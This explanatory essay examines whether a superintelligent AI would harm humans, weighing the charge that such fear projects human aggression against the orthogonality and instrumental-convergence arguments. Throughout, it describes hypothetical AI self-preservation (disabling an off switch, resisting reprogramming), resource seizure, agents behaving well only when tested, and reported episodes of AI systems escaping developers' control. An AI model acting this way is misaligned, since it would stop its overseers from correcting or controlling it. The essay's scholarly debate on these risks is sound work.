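# Would a superintelligent AI harm humans? The charge of projected human psychology and the analogy with human treatment of animals

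## What exactly is in dispute?

Researchers and writers disagree about whether a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would harm humans or even exterminate them. Some of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become and how fast. The rest is about whether such a system, if built, would have any motive to harm people.

One camp argues that a superintelligent AI would not harm humans, and that fear of AI extermination attributes human aggression, dominance and rivalry to machines that have no reason to share them. This is the projection argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, blamed stories of AI takeover on a "parochial alpha-male psychology". In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist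 Anthony Zador wrote that AI systems never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported in October that LeCun had not softened his view.

The other camp replies that a machine could do enormous damage without any ill will. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that the issue is "not malice, but indifference". Indifference here means giving no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans.

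Both claims could be true. Someone can agree with Pinker that a machine would feel no urge to conquer and still expect it to ruin the world for humans while pursuing some other goal. Arguing that a machine would not hate humans doesn't show that an indifferent machine would be safe, and much of the public debate overlooks this difference.

The hateful robot has a long history in fiction. The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) takes revenge on the maker who abandoned it. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", manufactured workers rise up and kill every human but one. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL, turns on its crew to save itself, and in *The Terminator* (1984), the defence network Skynet starts a nuclear war.

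### Terms

The words "nearly all" matter in the definition of superintelligence. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but isn't a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. Some critics reject the concept outright. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called it a science-fiction term in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. Pinker objects that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, so nobody can extrapolate a single quantity called intelligence from animals to humans to machines. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that people can argue over whether a short, heavy man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but nobody argues over whether a cruise ship is bigger than either. Alexander's argument is stronger on the meaning of the word, but it doesn't settle whether anyone will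 build a superintelligence or what it would do.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits or motives to something that is not human. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of a driver who complains that the car didn't want to start. The habit is harmless there, but it becomes harmful when people use it to predict what an unfamiliar system will do.

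A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. When a family driving to the coast stops for petrol, reaching the coast is the final goal and getting petrol is instrumental, because they don't want petrol for its own sake. Bostrom makes a similar point with tax returns, which most adults file every year without feeling any drive to do so.

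"Goal" need not imply feeling either. A machine can be said to have a goal if its actions steer toward some outcome and it finds another way when something blocks the first. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You can confidently predict where the car will end up even though you cannot predict a single turn.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis does not determine its position on the other. An accountant can use the same skill to find hidden money for the tax office or to hide it for a client. Bostrom's extreme examples are machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi, or make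 paperclips.

Bostrom has several replies to the objection that a mind clever enough to be dangerous would also see that paperclips are a stupid thing to live for. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and this skill can serve any end. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, then learning more facts, even moral facts, will not change an agent's goals. If Hume was wrong, an agent might still have a standing desire strong enough to override what it has learned, or might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty lets humans grasp moral truths. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. This preference may well be irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

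Bostrom states some limits to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower claim, also about possibility, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Bostrom adds that a machine with a simple goal such as making paperclips would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That is a separate claim about engineering, made in 2012, before developers began training their leading systems on huge quantities of human writing.

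The sceptics accept something very close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker wrote in 2015 that goals are extraneous to intelligence, and LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence supplies only the means. Pinker concludes from this premise that intelligence does not in itself lead to conquest, while Bostrom concludes that it does not lead to benevolence. Both inferences are sound, but neither establishes what goals an actual system will have.

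### Four routes to harm

Arguments about dangerous AI tend to run together four different stories about why a machine would hurt people.

In the simplest story, the machine bears malice toward humans. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an example in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page of their supplement: AIs take offence at having worked hard without pay, grow vengeful and turn on humanity. They reject this story because it requires resentment and a sense of fairness. They argue that a machine can be highly intelligent without the complex neural circuitry that underlies vengefulness in people.

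A machine with a drive to dominate values being on top for its own sake and need not hate anyone. In *R.U.R.* the robot Radius says he wants to be master over people and gives no further purpose. This scenario requires the machine to have something like a human appetite for rank. LeCun and Zador have it in mind when they trace the supposed link between intelligence and domination to the history of violent primates.

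A superintelligent AI could also harm people as a side effect of using resources. In Bostrom's example, a machine that calculates pi needs more computers to produce more digits, and the computers need electricity and space, so it covers farmland with data centres and solar panels until people can no longer feed themselves. Its plan contains no reference to people. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the paperclip machine that uses human bodies as raw material. He may be right that they are improbable, but that objection is different from the charge of projection, because the pi machine acts without anger or ambition.

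Finally, a machine might remove humans as a possible threat to its plans. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a coffee-fetching robot in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016). The robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, or even to kill whoever might reach for it. People figure in this plan only as obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a machine might also remove humans because, having built one superintelligence, they could build another, which would compete with the first.

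One scenario contains both of these last stories. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens by quoting an ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. For about three months, an AI expands around the human population, filling prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment" and kills them with biological weapons. The factories are an example of resource use, and the killings are an example of removing an obstacle. Pinker quotes the passage in disbelief. Whether or not the scenario is plausible, it does not depend on the AI hating people.

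A machine can pursue an outcome this stubbornly without emotion, as chess programs already do on a small scale. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, guarded its king and took Kasparov's pieces without feeling fear or dislike. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it had no passion for chess and no wish to prove itself, although a human player who lost those motives would be crippled. The example is limited, since Deep Blue's programmers chose its aim and its world had 64 squares, but it shows that a machine can competently obstruct and remove an opponent using search alone.

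Some sceptics extend the charge of projection to these cases too. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve what people asked of it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies that a person sent for coffee does not start accumulating all the resources in the world. Mitchell thinks people have modelled their picture of a single-minded machine on the large corporation, an idea that comes from the writer Ted Chiang. On this view, people are projecting obsessiveness rather than aggression. But a person sent for coffee also cares about many other things, and to expect the same restraint from a machine is to reason from human psychology again. Mitchell's demand that somebody show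 why a machine would be so relentless is still reasonable.

### A warning that both camps give

People who worry about extinction were warning against anthropomorphism well before Pinker's essay. Yudkowsky (2006) devoted the opening part of a draft chapter to the subject, and the chapter was published as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008).

The argument starts from genetics. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes working together, and each gene occurs independently in half the population. Then only (1/2)¹⁰ of individuals, or 1 in 1,024, have all ten, so natural selection can barely favour the adaptation. A complex adaptation can therefore evolve only if nearly every member of the species shares the genes for it. Joy, anger and disgust are adaptations of this kind, and every known human culture has them. Our ancestors never met a powerful intelligence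 that lacked these emotions, so they could predict others well by imagining themselves in their place. This method fails for minds with a different origin. Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with the pulp magazine cover on which a giant insect from space carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if an insect would find humans beautiful.

People make the mistake even when they know better. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God can be in many places at once. But when they retold stories about God, they described a being in one place who did one thing at a time. Barrett and Keil gave a separate group the same stories with God replaced by "Uncomp", a fictional supercomputer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. That group also humanised Uncomp, though significantly less than the first group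 humanised God.

The objection to projecting hatred onto an AI applies to kindness too. Affection and mercy evolved in humans just as anger did, so a reader who dismisses the vengeful robot as a projection cannot then assume a friendly one. Yudkowsky urges readers not to think up reasons why an arbitrary powerful system would be nice, and compares such a system to natural selection, which "isn't friendly, nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you alone". Biologists before the 1960s often expected selection to produce results that humans would find pleasant, and they were mistaken.

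Yudkowsky's caution is also a reason to doubt confident predictions of doom. The chapter describes the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", the argument that because a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument leaves out why a superintelligence would want to bake them. Yudkowsky's first example is the argument that an AI could wipe out humanity and therefore would. The claim that a machine would be indifferent to human lives is also a claim about its motives, so it needs evidence from how people build such machines and how the machines behave.

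Others in both camps have said much the same about human-like machines. Russell calls Hollywood's spontaneously evil robots "just silly". Mitchell complains, in a remark quoted at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), that the field has always used words like "thinking" and "understanding" too freely. Yudkowsky and Soares say they reject anthropomorphic arguments even when these favour their own side. They also warn of the opposite error, which they call mechanomorphism, of expecting an AI to blunder on like a runaway lawnmower without noticing that its owners wanted something else. They think a superintelligence would know what its owners wanted, but they doubt that it would care.

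With so much common ground, calling an argument anthropomorphic settles little until someone names the trait and asks how a machine might come to have it. Whether a superintelligence would harm humans then depends on the answers to more specific questions:

- Where do drives come from? If aggression and rivalry come only from natural selection, machines lack them. A language model, however, learns first to predict text, mostly written by humans, and might pick up human motives from it.
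- Does pursuing almost any goal lead a capable machine to seize resources and resist interference, as the thesis of instrumental convergence holds?
- What does the animal record show? Russell's "gorilla problem" asks whether humans can keep control over their future beside more intelligent machines, as gorillas could not beside humans.
- How do current AI systems behave when someone moves to shut them down, or when resources beyond their task are within reach?

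## Is the fear of AI a projection of human aggression?

People who call the fear of AI a projection rely on a theory about where drives come from. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter of the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, gives the fullest statement of it. LeCun and Zador added cases from animal behaviour in Scientific American the same year. The founder of *Skeptic* magazine, Michael Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, had already taken up Pinker's view and blamed doomsday scenarios on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

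1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end. It does not supply the end.
2. Humans want to dominate rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, favoured ancestors who did.
3. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, and nothing else in the way people build them produces the same drive.
4. So a superintelligent AI would have no drive to dominate or exterminate humans unless someone gave it one.
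5. People expect otherwise because the only highly intelligent creatures they know are humans, in whom intelligence and ambition come together.
6. The fear of extermination by AI is therefore unfounded.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else could produce such a drive, as the second half of step 3 claims. None of these writers defends that claim.

Pinker bases his distinction between intelligence and goals on the history of computing. Alan Turing explained reasoning as computation. Norbert Wiener explained purpose as control, in which a system compares the current state of the world with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. Neither account specifies which goal state a system has, so a machine could reason far better than any human without wanting to rule anyone. In human brains, Pinker writes, reasoning "comes bundled with goals such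 as dominating rivals and amassing resources", but he regards that as a fact about one species of primate. LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but do not make it want to dominate.

Some prominent people do reason in the way critics object to. According to Quanta Magazine, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that evolution has taught everything that wants to survive how to lie, and that AI agents can now acquire that wish. Hinton said of chatbots in a shutdown test, "They want to survive like we do." Bostrom and Yudkowsky, by contrast, did not appeal to evolved drives when they argued that AI is dangerous.

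Pinker and LeCun still hold the view, although both have added to it. In a 2023 post on Twitter, LeCun compared future AI to a politician's staff, who are often cleverer than their boss and mostly do not want the job. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports that he considers extinction by AI less likely than an asteroid strike. But in August 2025, after Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, LeCun answered that engineers should hardwire guardrails into AI systems, including submission to humans and empathy, which he likened to animal instincts. Engineers would have to do more under this proposal than under his 2019 article. If they have to build submission in, the lack of an evolutionary past does not guarantee it. The comparison with staff has a similar weakness, since staff can also take power, as Stalin did from an administrative post.

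In an open letter of September 2026, Pinker repeats that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate, according to a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. On 27 November he discussed with Shermer (2026) whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, an episode of Shermer's podcast. In the letter, Pinker also concedes that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release them so recklessly. He now lists bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints among the risks he takes seriously. His worry about unconstrained agents is hard to reconcile with a general dismissal of the fear, because an agent that has no wish to dominate but still needs constraining must be dangerous for some other reason.

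### Do clever animals want to dominate?

Many animals that aren't especially clever compete for rank, so a drive to dominate doesn't require much intelligence. The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described the pecking order of hens in the early 1920s, and female paper wasps fight over who will lay most of the eggs. It is harder to establish whether high intelligence brings the drive with it. LeCun and Zador offer elephants and orangutans as evidence that it does not.

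LeCun and Zador write in Scientific American that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males live in looser groups and fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Fieldwork supports their claim about the females. Shermin de Silva and colleagues (2017) found only weak signs of rank among wild Asian elephants in Sri Lanka. But they compared these animals with African savannah elephants in Kenya, whose females form a clear hierarchy in which older animals outrank younger ones, so African elephants would have been a poor example of a clever animal without hierarchy. The comparison still helps LeCun and Zador, because the two species differ sharply in how much rank matters to them, though nobody has shown that either is much cleverer than the other. De Silva and colleagues linked the difference to habitat, since food is more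 plentiful where the Sri Lankan elephants live.

The article understates aggression among orangutans. LeCun and Zador say that females do not seek dominance and that competing males occasionally fight over females. In Borneo, Anna Marzec and colleagues (2016) recorded a young female and a male together attacking an older female, who died of her wounds. It was the first report of a female orangutan killing another. A single killing in decades of observation is compatible with a weak interest in rank, but it shows that females can fight seriously.

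LeCun and Zador conclude from such cases that dominance-seeking follows testosterone more closely than intelligence. In humans, the hormone is a weak guide to aggression. Shawn Geniole and colleagues (2020) pooled the available studies and found a correlation of about 0.05 between people's usual testosterone level and their aggression, which means testosterone accounts for about 0.3% of the differences in aggression between people. When experimenters gave people extra testosterone, the average effect on aggression was too small to distinguish from zero. The hormone may matter more for status-seeking than for aggression. Among spotted hyenas, though, females often dominate males, and Colin Vullioud and colleagues (2019) found that the animal with more potential allies tended to win a confrontation whatever its sex or weight.

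None of this weakens the projection argument much. Testosterone is just one way evolution could have produced a drive to dominate, and the argument requires only that the drive came from something other than intelligence.

The article's remark that people who seek power are rarely the smartest is true only in a weak sense. Timothy Judge and colleagues (2004) combined many studies and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership after statistical corrections. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish politicians had scored above the population average on the ability tests that men took when called up for military service. Intelligence seems to help people get power a little, but that doesn't mean it makes them want power.

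The animal evidence therefore favours the view that intelligence and the wish to dominate can vary separately. Comparing elephants with orangutans can show that evolution produces intelligent animals with different desires. But every animal in these studies evolved, so even further fieldwork cannot show what a mind produced by training will want.

Intelligence gives an animal more ways to act on a motive it already has. Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp (2004) collected reports of primates deceiving one another and found that species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain involved in complex thought, deceived more often. A baboon that wants a rival's food can attack, as a hen would by pecking, or it can pretend to have seen a leopard. So even if LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, a machine that acquired such a drive from another source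 would be more dangerous the more intelligent it was.

### Can rivalry arise without evolution?

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested something close to this in 2017. They put two simple AI agents in a video game called Gathering, where each earned points only by collecting apples. Each agent could also fire a beam that knocked the other out of the game for a while. The researchers trained the agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. The agents learned to leave each other alone when apples were plentiful and to shoot each other when apples were scarce.

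Leibo's team also varied the size of the agents' neural networks, a rough measure of how complicated a strategy they could learn. In Gathering, agents with larger networks became more aggressive. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunted prey and got a larger reward if both were near the prey when it was caught. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in this game. Greater ability made agents more aggressive or more cooperative, depending on which behaviour brought more reward.

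This agrees with Pinker's claim that intelligence has no built-in direction. It also counts against the assumption that only natural selection can produce rivalry, since agents with no ancestors and no hormones learned to attack a competitor. A defender of the projection argument could fairly object that the researchers supplied both the shortage and the weapon. The agents also had no desire for rank, and they shot because shooting got them more apples. But such an agent could still harm a person in its way without any desire to dominate. Harvard's Pinker and Berkeley's Russell would agree on that description of the agents but disagree about how often the real world resembles the game.

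The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, of the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, defends a stricter view of self-preservation than LeCun's. He belongs to the enactive school, which holds that real agency requires an organisation like that of a living cell. A cell constantly rebuilds itself from materials it takes in and dies if it stops, so everything around it is good or bad for its survival. A language model is different because its words do not repair or damage the network that produces them. Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that a machine that truly cared about surviving would put its own existence ahead of its users' tasks, and might, for example, refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky.

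Di Paolo may be right about what caring involves, but a program can be hard to remove without caring about anything or having anything like a survival instinct. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet. It could check whether a computer already held a copy of itself, but Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. People had great trouble getting rid of it. Morris built in this persistence on purpose, so the case does not show that persistence will arise without being designed. Training on human writing is another possible source of such behaviour, one missing from the projection argument as it was made in 2019.

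### The corporation as a model

Mitchell's comparison of the feared machine with a corporation goes back to Ted Chiang. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that learns to pick strawberries, keeps getting better at it, and eventually turns the whole world into strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies already behave this way, since they pursue growth and market share without asking whether they should. In his view, Silicon Valley tried to imagine a superintelligence and came up with unrestrained capitalism. He later wrote in The New Yorker, in a line that Quanta Magazine quotes, that capitalism is the machine that will do anything to stop people from switching it off.

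Chiang's version fits the paperclip machine better than Pinker's "alpha-male psychology" does, because the machine is single-minded and has no interest in status. But it offers little comfort. Chiang's point depends on companies really behaving like the machine, and companies are not animals with evolved instincts. In 2006 the American judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the big tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. The companies had no wish to kill their customers, but many died because the companies wanted to sell cigarettes. If the feared machine resembles a corporation, it resembles something that has already caused a great many deaths without malice.

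Chiang's comparison of AI to corporations has limits. Corporations are run by people with evolved ambitions, so they aren't a clean example of goal-seeking systems without human drives. People also restrain corporations. Employees can refuse orders or talk to journalists, and courts and regulators can intervene. A superintelligent AI might not depend on employees who could resist it in these ways. The comparison is most useful as a reminder that incentives can make something relentless, and that AI companies operate under strong incentives.

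### Natural selection or domestication?

Those incentives are the starting point for an argument that evolution could shape AI after all. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made it in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection doesn't need genes or sex. Hendrycks follows the biologist Richard Lewontin, who reduced it to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
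- Retention: later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from.
- Differential fitness: individuals with some traits leave more copies than individuals with others.

AI development can meet all of these conditions. Companies produce many versions of their systems, build new versions from the code and data of old ones, and watch customers adopt some far more widely than others. Hendrycks argues that, over time, competition between companies and between militaries would favour systems that replace human workers, deceive people and gain power. For example, a company that lets its AI act without supervision can undercut a rival that pays people to check each decision, and an AI that hides an awkward fact may keep a customer whom an honest AI would lose. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish because their behaviour helps them to spread at the expense of others, without implying that they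 feel anything.

Evolution also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether this would protect humans. Animals help their relatives, who share many of their genes, and they help partners who will return the favour. He doubts that either mechanism would protect humans much, because AI systems would be more like one another than like humans, and humans would have little to offer in return to machines that did everything better.

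A small advantage in being copied can make a rare trait common if nothing counteracts it. Suppose that 1% of the AI agents in use are unruly, meaning that they work around restrictions to finish their jobs, and the rest are obedient. Suppose also that each time customers replace their agents, an unruly agent leaves on average 1.1 times as many copies as an obedient one. After *n* rounds, the ratio of unruly to obedient agents has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ. After 50 rounds that factor is about 117, and unruly agents make up 54% of the total.

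If the developers test all the agents before each round and withdraw a fraction *d* of the unruly ones, the growth factor per round falls to 1.1 × (1 − *d*). The unruly type dwindles when this is less than 1, which happens when *d* is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. If half of the unruly agents recognise the test and behave well during it, the developers have to catch more than 18% of the other half to get the same result. The figures are invented, but the calculation shows that competition alone doesn't determine the outcome, which depends on how much customers gain from unruly agents and how many of those agents the developers can find.

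The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development may satisfy the minimal definition of natural selection, but they deny that this makes selfish machines likely. They borrow the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent agents with foresight decide which variants reproduce, the less the process resembles evolution in the wild. They think AI development is more like the breeding of domestic animals. Customers want obedient, harmless systems, so even a ruthless market could select for docility. Boudry also argues that intelligence does not imply dominance in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, written for a general audience.

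Breeding can change temperament fast. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment on silver foxes, and in each generation his team allowed only the tamest to breed. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the project after him, reported in 1999 that 18% of the tenth generation were eager for human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters like dogs. By the twentieth generation the figure was 35%. The team did not start with wild foxes, because the fur-farm stock it used had already lived near people for decades. The same institute also successfully bred a second line for aggression towards people. The result of domestication depends on what the breeder selects for, and an army might not select for gentleness.

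Breeders also get traits they did not select for. Poultry breeders who choose hens by how many eggs each one lays can end up with birds that peck their cagemates to death, because a hen can lay more by bullying the others. William Muir (1996) instead selected whole families of hens by how well they did when housed together. Yearly deaths in the group cages fell from 68% in the second generation to about 9% in the fourth, and egg production rose. This result partly supports Boudry and Friederich, because a better selection rule solved the problem within a few generations. But the solution depended on a breeder noticing the problem, which was easy because hens were dying.

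Something similar has happened with chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had unintentionally made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. The update did move the system in the direction that Boudry and Friederich expect, toward pleasing people, but it rewarded a pleasing manner more than usefulness. Similarly, a system selected for seeming docile may not be docile when it is unobserved.

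If Hendrycks is right, deception and resistance to control should become more common with each commercially successful generation of AI, especially where competition is fierce and safety checks reduce sales. If Boudry and Friederich are right, those traits should become rarer as developers find and remove them, and customers should abandon unruly systems. Running the same tests on successive models would help show which view is correct, provided the models cannot recognise the tests. So would comparing markets where buyers can easily see bad behaviour, such as a customer-service bot insulting people, with markets where they cannot, such as an agent quietly falsifying a financial report.

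Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could pose a grave danger if they went feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computers and electricity, because people would no longer be choosing which systems survive. But domestication better describes systems that companies still train, test and sell. How reassuring that is depends on how careful the companies are, and Pinker himself has admitted that their recklessness surprised him.

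### What would follow if the fear were a projection?

Explaining why people believe something does not show that the belief is false. Humans probably evolved to fear snakes, for example, but adders are still dangerous. The projection argument is therefore flawed if its only evidence that machines are safe is the psychology of the people who fear them.

Writers explain the fear in several ways. Pinker places it in a long tradition of "tech prophecy" from Prometheus and Faust to alarms about nanotechnology. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier technological dooms that have not destroyed civilisation. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* blames an industry that has cultivated a myth of "super-smart men" whose creations nobody else can understand. Mitchell says in Quanta Magazine that people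 worry about chatbots because chatbots talk, and that nobody worries that a video-generating program will fight to avoid being switched off.

All of these could be partly true without settling whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Palladium acknowledges that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which readers should judge apart from the general pattern. The long list of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if a forecast of human extinction had come true, nobody would be around to add it to the list.

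The origin of a belief matters when the belief has no other support. Someone who fears AI only because clever people have often been conquerors has a poor reason for the fear, and Pinker is right to reject it. But without that reason, the person should have no opinion about whether AI is dangerous, rather than believe that it is safe. Pinker's objection doesn't affect a fear based on the coffee robot or the pi machine, since neither example depends on human ambition.

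The charge of projection also tends to make the debate personal. In a post that Pinker quotes in his open letter, Alexander complained that Pinker's contributions amounted to saying that "we're only scared of AI because we're male". Pinker denied attacking anyone and replied that criticizing an idea is not criticizing a person. That is a fair reply about manners, but explaining a view by its holders' psychology always risks sounding like a remark about them, and it gives them little argument to answer.

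Several people who warn against projecting human aggression onto AI project gentler human traits onto it instead. Shermer quotes Pinker's suggestion that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone. Pinker was partly teasing, but a machine has no more reason to resemble a woman than a man. In a 2026 opinion piece, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh writes that people may be projecting status-seeking and dominance onto machines. He then suggests that the highest intelligence could turn out to be kind, partly because the most intelligent people one meets tend to be kind. This is the same kind of inference from people to machines that he warns against. Rafizadeh also says that he is not using the usual definition of intelligence. His definition includes taking other people's perspective and avoiding needless suffering, which makes the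 link to kindness true largely by definition.

Pinker and his opponents agree that intelligence does not set goals, so neither side can infer kindness or cruelty from it. A machine might still harm people through its use of resources or because they are in its way. Pinker calls stories of this kind, such as one in which an AI floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, "self-refuting". He argues that they require humans brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to hand it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but cannot work out what its users meant. He adds that engineers in rich countries have cut deaths from accidents at home, at work and on the roads by more than 95% since the early twentieth century, and he expects the same culture of safety to apply to AI.

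This is a serious argument about the competence of engineers and what machines will understand, but it does not depend on the charge of projection. Parts of it have also held up better than others. Pinker wrote in 2019 that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times described several episodes in which AI systems seemed to have escaped their developers' control and gone on hacking sprees. The newspaper's commentary argued that the systems were still under their handlers' control, and blamed the handlers for encouraging the behaviour and not paying attention. Even if that is right, companies had failed to take the precautions on which Pinker's optimism depends.

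Some critics think that the idea of harm without malice still assumes a human mind. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss whether a chess program "wants" to win as a question of definitions, while much of their case only makes sense if machines will come to want things as conscious beings do. But a player can rely on a chess program to defend its king whether or not it is conscious, so the objection fails for predictions about chess programs, which don't depend on what the program feels. It is fair to ask whether a general-purpose AI will pursue its aims as consistently, but knowing whether it is conscious wouldn't answer that question.

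Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without addressing instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals lead to some of the same instrumental ones. The disagreement shows in Pinker's phrase about human reasoning, which puts "amassing resources" beside "dominating rivals" as if both were motives that humans happened to evolve. The wish to dominate rivals may well be one, but resources help an agent achieve almost any goal. Russell pressed LeCun on a similar point about self-preservation in 2019.

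## How could a machine harm people without wishing to?

Survival and resources help an agent with almost anything it might be trying to do. From this, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of any design will protect themselves and gather resources unless their builders deliberately prevent it. Bostrom stated the idea more carefully in 2012 and named it the instrumental convergence thesis.

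### The chess robot

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk by Omohundro, applies the argument to a robot that exists only to play chess. The robot would have reasons to pursue aims that are not in its instructions. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the plug. It would win fewer games of chess if its owners reprogrammed it to play draughts, so it has a reason to keep its goal as it is. A better search algorithm would help in every future game, so it has a reason to improve itself. More computers would let it look further ahead, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to care who loses them.

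Omohundro doubts that engineers could stop an intelligent system from improving itself by forbidding it, because the system would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. Even giving the system a revulsion at changing its own code might fail, because it could build another machine to do the work.

Omohundro calls these aims "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. The chess robot needs no such urge to guard its plug, just as people need none to file their tax returns. It guards the plug because it would win fewer games otherwise. Omohundro added to the confusion by saying that the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

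*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as ways of getting other people's resources. A machine would choose domination only where it worked better than the alternatives, including trade. Omohundro's argument doesn't require the appetite for dominance that Pinker and LeCun deny a machine would have.

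By the same argument, a machine might even acquire something like vengefulness. A threat of revenge deters attackers only if they believe it, and carrying it out often does the avenger more harm than good. A machine might therefore give itself a real preference for retaliation and make that preference visible to its rivals. Omohundro credits this case to the researcher Carl Shulman and treats it as an odd exception to the rule that machines will protect their goals. But it shows that a machine could acquire a human-like motive by calculation, without having evolved it.

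Omohundro's argument about rationality is weaker. Suppose a machine prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending money without ending up better off. Omohundro infers that a machine able to inspect itself will remove such inconsistencies until it behaves like the ideal agent of economics, which always picks the action with the highest expected value. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that calculating the expected value of every action would take too much computation for any real machine, and that a machine might judge it dangerous to become such an agent. Bostrom adds that inconsistent beliefs do little harm to someone who never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. These objections don't undermine the prediction about the plug, because a machine doesn't have to be perfectly rational to notice that it can't finish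 a job once someone has switched it off.

### Bostrom's conditions

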